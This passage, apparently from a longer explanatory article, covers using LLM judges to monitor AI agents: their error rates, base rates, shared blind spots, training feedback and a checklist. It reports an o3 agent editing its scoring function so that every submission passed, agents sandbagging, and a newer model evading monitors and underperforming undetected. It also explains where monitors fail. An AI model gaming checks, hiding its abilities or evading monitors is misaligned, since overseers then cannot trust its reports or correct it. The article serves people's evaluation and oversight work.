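Other judges review an action before it happens. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and asks the user's permission for anything beyond it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode in which a separate agent gives or refuses that permission. In the paper's illustrative figures from inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and denied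 7. Codex found a safer way forward after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask the user after 3.

With the judge, people dealt with 3 requests instead of 720. By comparison, examiners marked at least two in five Linguaskill tests. We can't tell from these counts whether the 713 approvals were right. If all 7 denials were justified and 4 of the approved actions were harmful, the judge caught only 7 of 11 harmful actions. Still, a user who gets 720 requests probably approves most of them without reading, and some users get so tired of the requests that they switch to a mode with no restrictions.

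### When failures are rare

Linguaskill's software made serious errors on 3.4% of tests, but serious misbehaviour by AI agents can be far rarer. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that an earlier OpenAI monitor covered tens of millions of agent records and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, at most about one per 10,000 records, and none at the highest level. A judge that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless records would have raised at least 200,000 false alerts.

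Suppose a judge checks 100,000 outputs, of which 0.5% are bad. It catches 90% of the bad ones and clears 98% of the good ones.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Good outputs | 1,990 | 97,510 | 99,500 |
| Total | 2,440 | 97,560 | 100,000 |

Only about 18% of the flags are right (450 ÷ 2,440), because the judge has many more good outputs to get wrong than bad ones to catch. Overall accuracy is misleading here. The judge is correct on 98.0% of the outputs, but a judge that cleared everything without reading it would be correct on 99.5%.

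Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested judges on agent records that people had labelled for misbehaviour. With each judge set to flag 5% of the harmless records, the strongest judges caught nearly all the reward hacking, where an agent cheats to get a better score. In one record, every judge detected that OpenAI's o3 had edited the function that scored its work so that every submission passed. The strongest judges also caught about 80% of the sandbagging, where an agent hides what it can do.

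Those are good results, but when failures are rare, a 5% false-alarm rate means that most flags are wrong. Among 100,000 outputs with 500 cases of sandbagging, such a judge would flag 400 of the cases along with 4,975 harmless outputs, so about one flag in 13 would be right. With 10 cases instead of 500, it would be about one in 600. Hall and Thompson conclude that the judges they tested aren't good enough for uses that require catching nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is.

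### From flags to a failure rate

A developer who knows a judge's error rates can work out how many outputs are really bad. If the true rate is r, the judge flags 90% of the bad outputs and 2% of the rest:

flag rate = 0.90 × r + 0.02 × (1 − r) = 0.02 + 0.88 × r

In the example the flag rate is 2.44%, so:

r = (0.0244 − 0.02) ÷ 0.88 = 0.005

This recovers the true rate of 0.5%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

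Measuring an LLM judge's error rates requires outputs with trusted labels, since its verdicts alone can't show where it is wrong. Zhu recommends reporting both how often the judge accepts outputs it should reject and how often it rejects outputs it should accept.

For rare failures, the correction is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. Suppose the developer measures that rate on 10,000 outputs that people have confirmed are good, and gets roughly 2%, give or take 0.27 points. If the real figure is 1.73%, the formula gives a failure rate of 0.80%, and if it is 2.27%, the formula gives 0.19%. Even with 10,000 labels, the estimate is uncertain by a factor of four. If 10% of outputs were bad, the same uncertainty would move the estimate only between about 9.7% and 10.3%. So Hall and Thompson's advice to use judges for estimating how common misbehaviour is works much better when it is common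 than when it is rare.

Random human checks don't solve the problem, because a sample of 200 of the 100,000 outputs would contain one bad case on average and would have a 37% chance of containing none.

Checking more of the outputs that are likely to be bad, then correcting the estimate for that oversampling, works much better. If people review a random 200 of the 2,440 flagged outputs, they should find about 37 bad ones. Each reviewed output represents 12.2 flagged ones, so the estimate is about 450 bad outputs among those flagged, give or take about 130.

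The 50 bad outputs that the judge cleared are harder to find, since only about one cleared output in 2,000 is bad. If people checked 200 cleared outputs at random and found nothing, the rest could still include well over 1,000 bad ones. People can find more of the misses by sampling from the cleared outputs that the judge scored as most suspicious. Suppose the 5,000 with the highest scores contain 40 of the 50 misses. People who review 500 of those at random will find about four, each representing ten misses in the group of 5,000.

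The other 92,560 cleared outputs contain the remaining 10 failures. A sample of 500 would probably include none of them, and if it included one, the developer would estimate about 185 failures instead of 10. So a developer can estimate with fairly little review how often the judge nearly caught a failure, but not how often it confidently cleared one.

### When the judge and the judged share blind spots

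An LLM judge and the model it oversees may have been trained on much the same text, and may even be the same model, unlike a human examiner and a candidate, who learned English in different ways, usually from different people. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) note in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that AI developers often build monitors from their own internal models.

Earlier research had found that LLM judges favour their own answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they also favour other models that make similar mistakes. Nine judges, working without an answer key, marked 39 models' written answers to exam-style questions drawn from a set of 8,707. The researchers also gave the models the same questions in multiple-choice form to find out which models actually did better.

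One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, wrongly ranked its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B above Llama-3.1-70B. It marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama's, but on the multiple-choice version Qwen2.5-7B got 41% and Llama got 51%.

To measure similarity, the researchers started from an existing formula:

similarity = (observed overlap − overlap expected by chance) ÷ (1 − overlap expected by chance)

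Overlap is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, would overlap on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually overlap on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the formula to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for the probability each model gave to each option.

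The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher the judge scored it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this is legitimate, because accurate models tend to resemble an accurate judge. But with accuracy controlled for, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. The most likely explanation is that a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer itself.

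Choosing a judge from another company therefore isn't enough, since models from different companies can be similar too. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Faulty answer keys could explain some of this similarity, because they would make several strong models look wrong in the same way. The models tested are now old, and the study used exam questions, so we don't know how far the result applies to judges that look for misbehaviour.

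If it does apply, a second judge adds less protection than it seems to. The judge in the example missed 50 bad outputs. A second judge that also catches 90%, and whose errors are unrelated to the first judge's, would catch 45 of those and miss 5. If it instead misses half of the outputs the first judge missed, 25 remain. In either case, flagging every output that either judge flags could nearly double the false alarms, to about 3,940.

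A judge can also be too easily persuaded by the record it reads. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Hall and Thompson quote METR's warning that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose record it was reading. The agents were also OpenAI's, so shared training may have contributed, but a human might also start to sympathise with an agent after reading several hundred pages of its explanations.

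### When nobody can mark the work

Speaking examiners usually speak better English than the candidates they mark, so their scores are a sensible standard for an automated scorer. But for difficult software or legal analysis, the people available to judge the work may know less about the subject than the model does.

*Aligned to whom?* (Lopopolo, 2026) argues that this has already damaged AI-written software. Models often add code to handle errors that can't occur. Lopopolo, a software engineer, thinks they do so because non-experts rewarded it during training, presumably because it looked careful. Lopopolo extends the argument to every LLM judge and rubric, and suspects that models have equally bad habits in accounting and law that a software engineer can't see. This is an argument rather than an experiment, and models could also have picked up the coding habit from human code. But if Lopopolo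 is right, a judge could agree perfectly with non-experts and still reward bad work.

One way around the problem is for developers to plant faults themselves. A developer could take 100 pieces of software that experts have approved, put a known security hole into half of them, and see which ones the judge flags. The developer already knows where the holes are, so nobody has to find them. Zhu did much the same by building science answers to specification.

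But planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones. Researchers produced most of the sandbagging records in Hall and Thompson's test by telling models to sabotage their tasks, then removing the instruction from the record. An agent that sandbags without being told to may leave fewer clues, so the 80% catch rate could be too high for natural cases.

Developers can also look at how users react afterwards, as OpenAI does, because reactions can reveal failures that users haven't noticed. But users may also react well to a bad answer. For example, a client may be happy with bad tax advice until the tax office contacts them.

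Developers could drop human standards and build the scale from the judges' ratings alone, as Sachdeva and Boudol did with nine models' ratings of hateful comments. Their scale put the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale, with a rank correlation of 0.916, but the two scales differed at the severe end. Compared with the milder questions, the models needed much stronger evidence than people did to rate a comment as dehumanising or as calling for violence or genocide. A developer who used the models' scale to decide which comments a person should see could get the order nearly right but put the cut-off in the wrong place.

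### When verdicts feed back into training

When a developer trains a model on a judge's verdicts, the judge's error rates can change along with the model.

Suppose the developer trains the model to avoid whatever the judge flags. In the example, the judge catches 450 of the 500 bad outputs, or 90%. If training removes 90% of the failures the judge can detect and none of the others, 45 detectable failures and 50 undetectable ones remain. The same judge now catches 47% of failures.

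The correction formula would also give a wrong estimate. The judge would flag about 2,043 outputs, and with the old catch rate of 90%, the formula would estimate about 49 failures when there are actually 95. The model has improved a lot, but the developer would think it had improved twice as much. The developer would need fresh human labels to discover the error.

This makes a drop in flags hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra got roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It also reports that Astra is harder to monitor. The model has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests without being detected and sometimes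 got past the internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

If a monitor's catch rate fell from 90% to 45%, correct flags would halve without any improvement in behaviour. A lower catch rate probably doesn't fully explain Astra's results. OpenAI's other tests also suggest that Astra respects security limits better than Sol did, and the evasion happened mostly when OpenAI had told it to evade. But the number of flags can't show whether behaviour improved without a separate estimate of how many failures the monitor missed for each model.

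Some developers will want to train on a judge's verdicts anyway. They can keep a different judge and some human labels out of training and use them only for checking. Goel and colleagues give another reason to prefer judges that differ from the model. When they trained strong models on weaker models' labels, the strong models improved more if their mistakes had differed from the weaker models' mistakes.

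### Combining a few human labels with many verdicts

When failures are common, a small number of human labels can go a long way. Statisticians introduced a method called prediction-powered inference in 2023 for cases like this, where a machine has labelled everything and people have labelled a small random sample. In its simplest form:

estimate = judge's average on everything + (human average − judge's average) on the sample

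Suppose an LLM judge passes 80% of a chatbot's 10,000 answers. People check a random 400 and pass 70% of them, while the judge passes 78% of the same 400. The judge's pass rate is 8 points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate of the chatbot's pass rate is 80 − 8 = 72%.

The people's labels alone would have given an estimate of 70%, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points. If the people and the judge disagreed on 12% of the sample, the combined estimate would have a margin of error of about 3.4 points. Without the judge, people would have had to label about 700 answers to get the same precision.

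If the human labels are right, the method corrects any average bias in the judge, even one the developer doesn't know about. With a better judge, fewer human labels are needed. If the judge in this example disagreed with people on more than about 22% of answers, the combined estimate would be worse than one based on the human labels alone. Later versions of the method avoid this by giving less weight to a poor judge's verdicts.

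The developer has to label a random sample of answers or weight each label according to how likely that answer was to be picked. If the developer labels only answers that users complained about, the correction will apply only to that kind of answer.

### Can the judge replace a person?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a test of whether an LLM judge can do a human rater's job. Suppose Maria, Tom and Wei have all rated the same 100 answers. The test compares how well Maria and the judge each agree with Tom and Wei, then repeats the comparison with Tom and with Wei in Maria's place. The judge passes if it matches or beats at least half of the people, after an allowance for how much cheaper it is.

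It is fairer to expect an LLM judge to agree with people about as well as another person would than to expect it to match a single human score. In trials with six LLMs on ten collections of language and image tasks, some LLMs met this standard, and the wording of the prompt affected how well an LLM judged.

The test needs the same people to rate every answer, which testing organisations and AI developers rarely arrange. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. Software draws a few human ratings for each answer to make an all-human panel, then replaces one rating with the judge's to make a mixed panel. It repeats this many times with different random samples of answers. The judge passes if the ratings within the mixed panels agree about as closely as those within the all-human panels.

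About 100 answers were often enough, and LLMs passed in about half of the cases tested. The result depended mainly on the task, so a developer can't assume that a judge that passed on one task will pass on another.

Neither test is very informative about rare failures. If 0.5% of outputs are bad, a random sample of 100 will contain no bad ones 61% of the time, and a judge that never flagged anything could pass, so the developer needs to add known bad cases to the sample.

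### A checklist for using an LLM judge

Coverage is easy to forget. A judge that catches 90% of the bad records it sees, but sees only 80% of all records, catches 72% of bad records overall. monika_j and Hobbhahn want independent evaluators to work inside AI companies and test, among other things, whether monitors cover every internal use, whether they would detect a rogue agent, and whether the monitors themselves can be trusted. Apollo Research has announced a pilot with OpenAI.

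A judge can also fail to return a verdict on a record it receives. Two newer Claude models refused to label the records in Hall and Thompson's study, and Zhu's judge sometimes gave unusable output. A developer should count missing verdicts and send those cases to another judge or a person, because treating them as cleared would hide any failures in them.

The steps below are listed in the order they would be used. "Argued for" means that people have given reasons for a step, but the studies covered here didn't test whether it works.

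| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Decide what the verdict should measure, and check that the judge receives enough information to measure it | Argued for |
| 2. Check that every record reaches the judge and gets a verdict | Argued for, though studies of text show verdicts going missing |
| 3. Get trusted labels from several people, or plant known faults | Adjusting for severity tested on speech, planted points on text |
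| 4. Measure missed failures and false alarms separately, with enough bad cases to count | Tested on text |
| 5. Change something irrelevant, then something important, and see whether the verdict changes | Tested on text, and for tone of voice on speech |
| 6. Find out whether a second judge misses the same cases | Shared errors tested on text |
| 7. Set a threshold that gives reviewers time to look properly, and hide the verdict from them at first | Escalation tested on speech; hiding the verdict argued for |
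| 8. Have people check some of the cleared cases, with more checks on the suspicious ones | Random checks tested on text; targeted checks argued for |
| 9. Use the human labels to correct the judge's totals | Tested on text |
| 10. Rescore a fixed set of cases whenever the judge changes | Tested on text |
| 11. Measure the error rates again whenever the model being judged changes | Argued for |
| 12. Keep one judge and some human labels out of training | Argued for |
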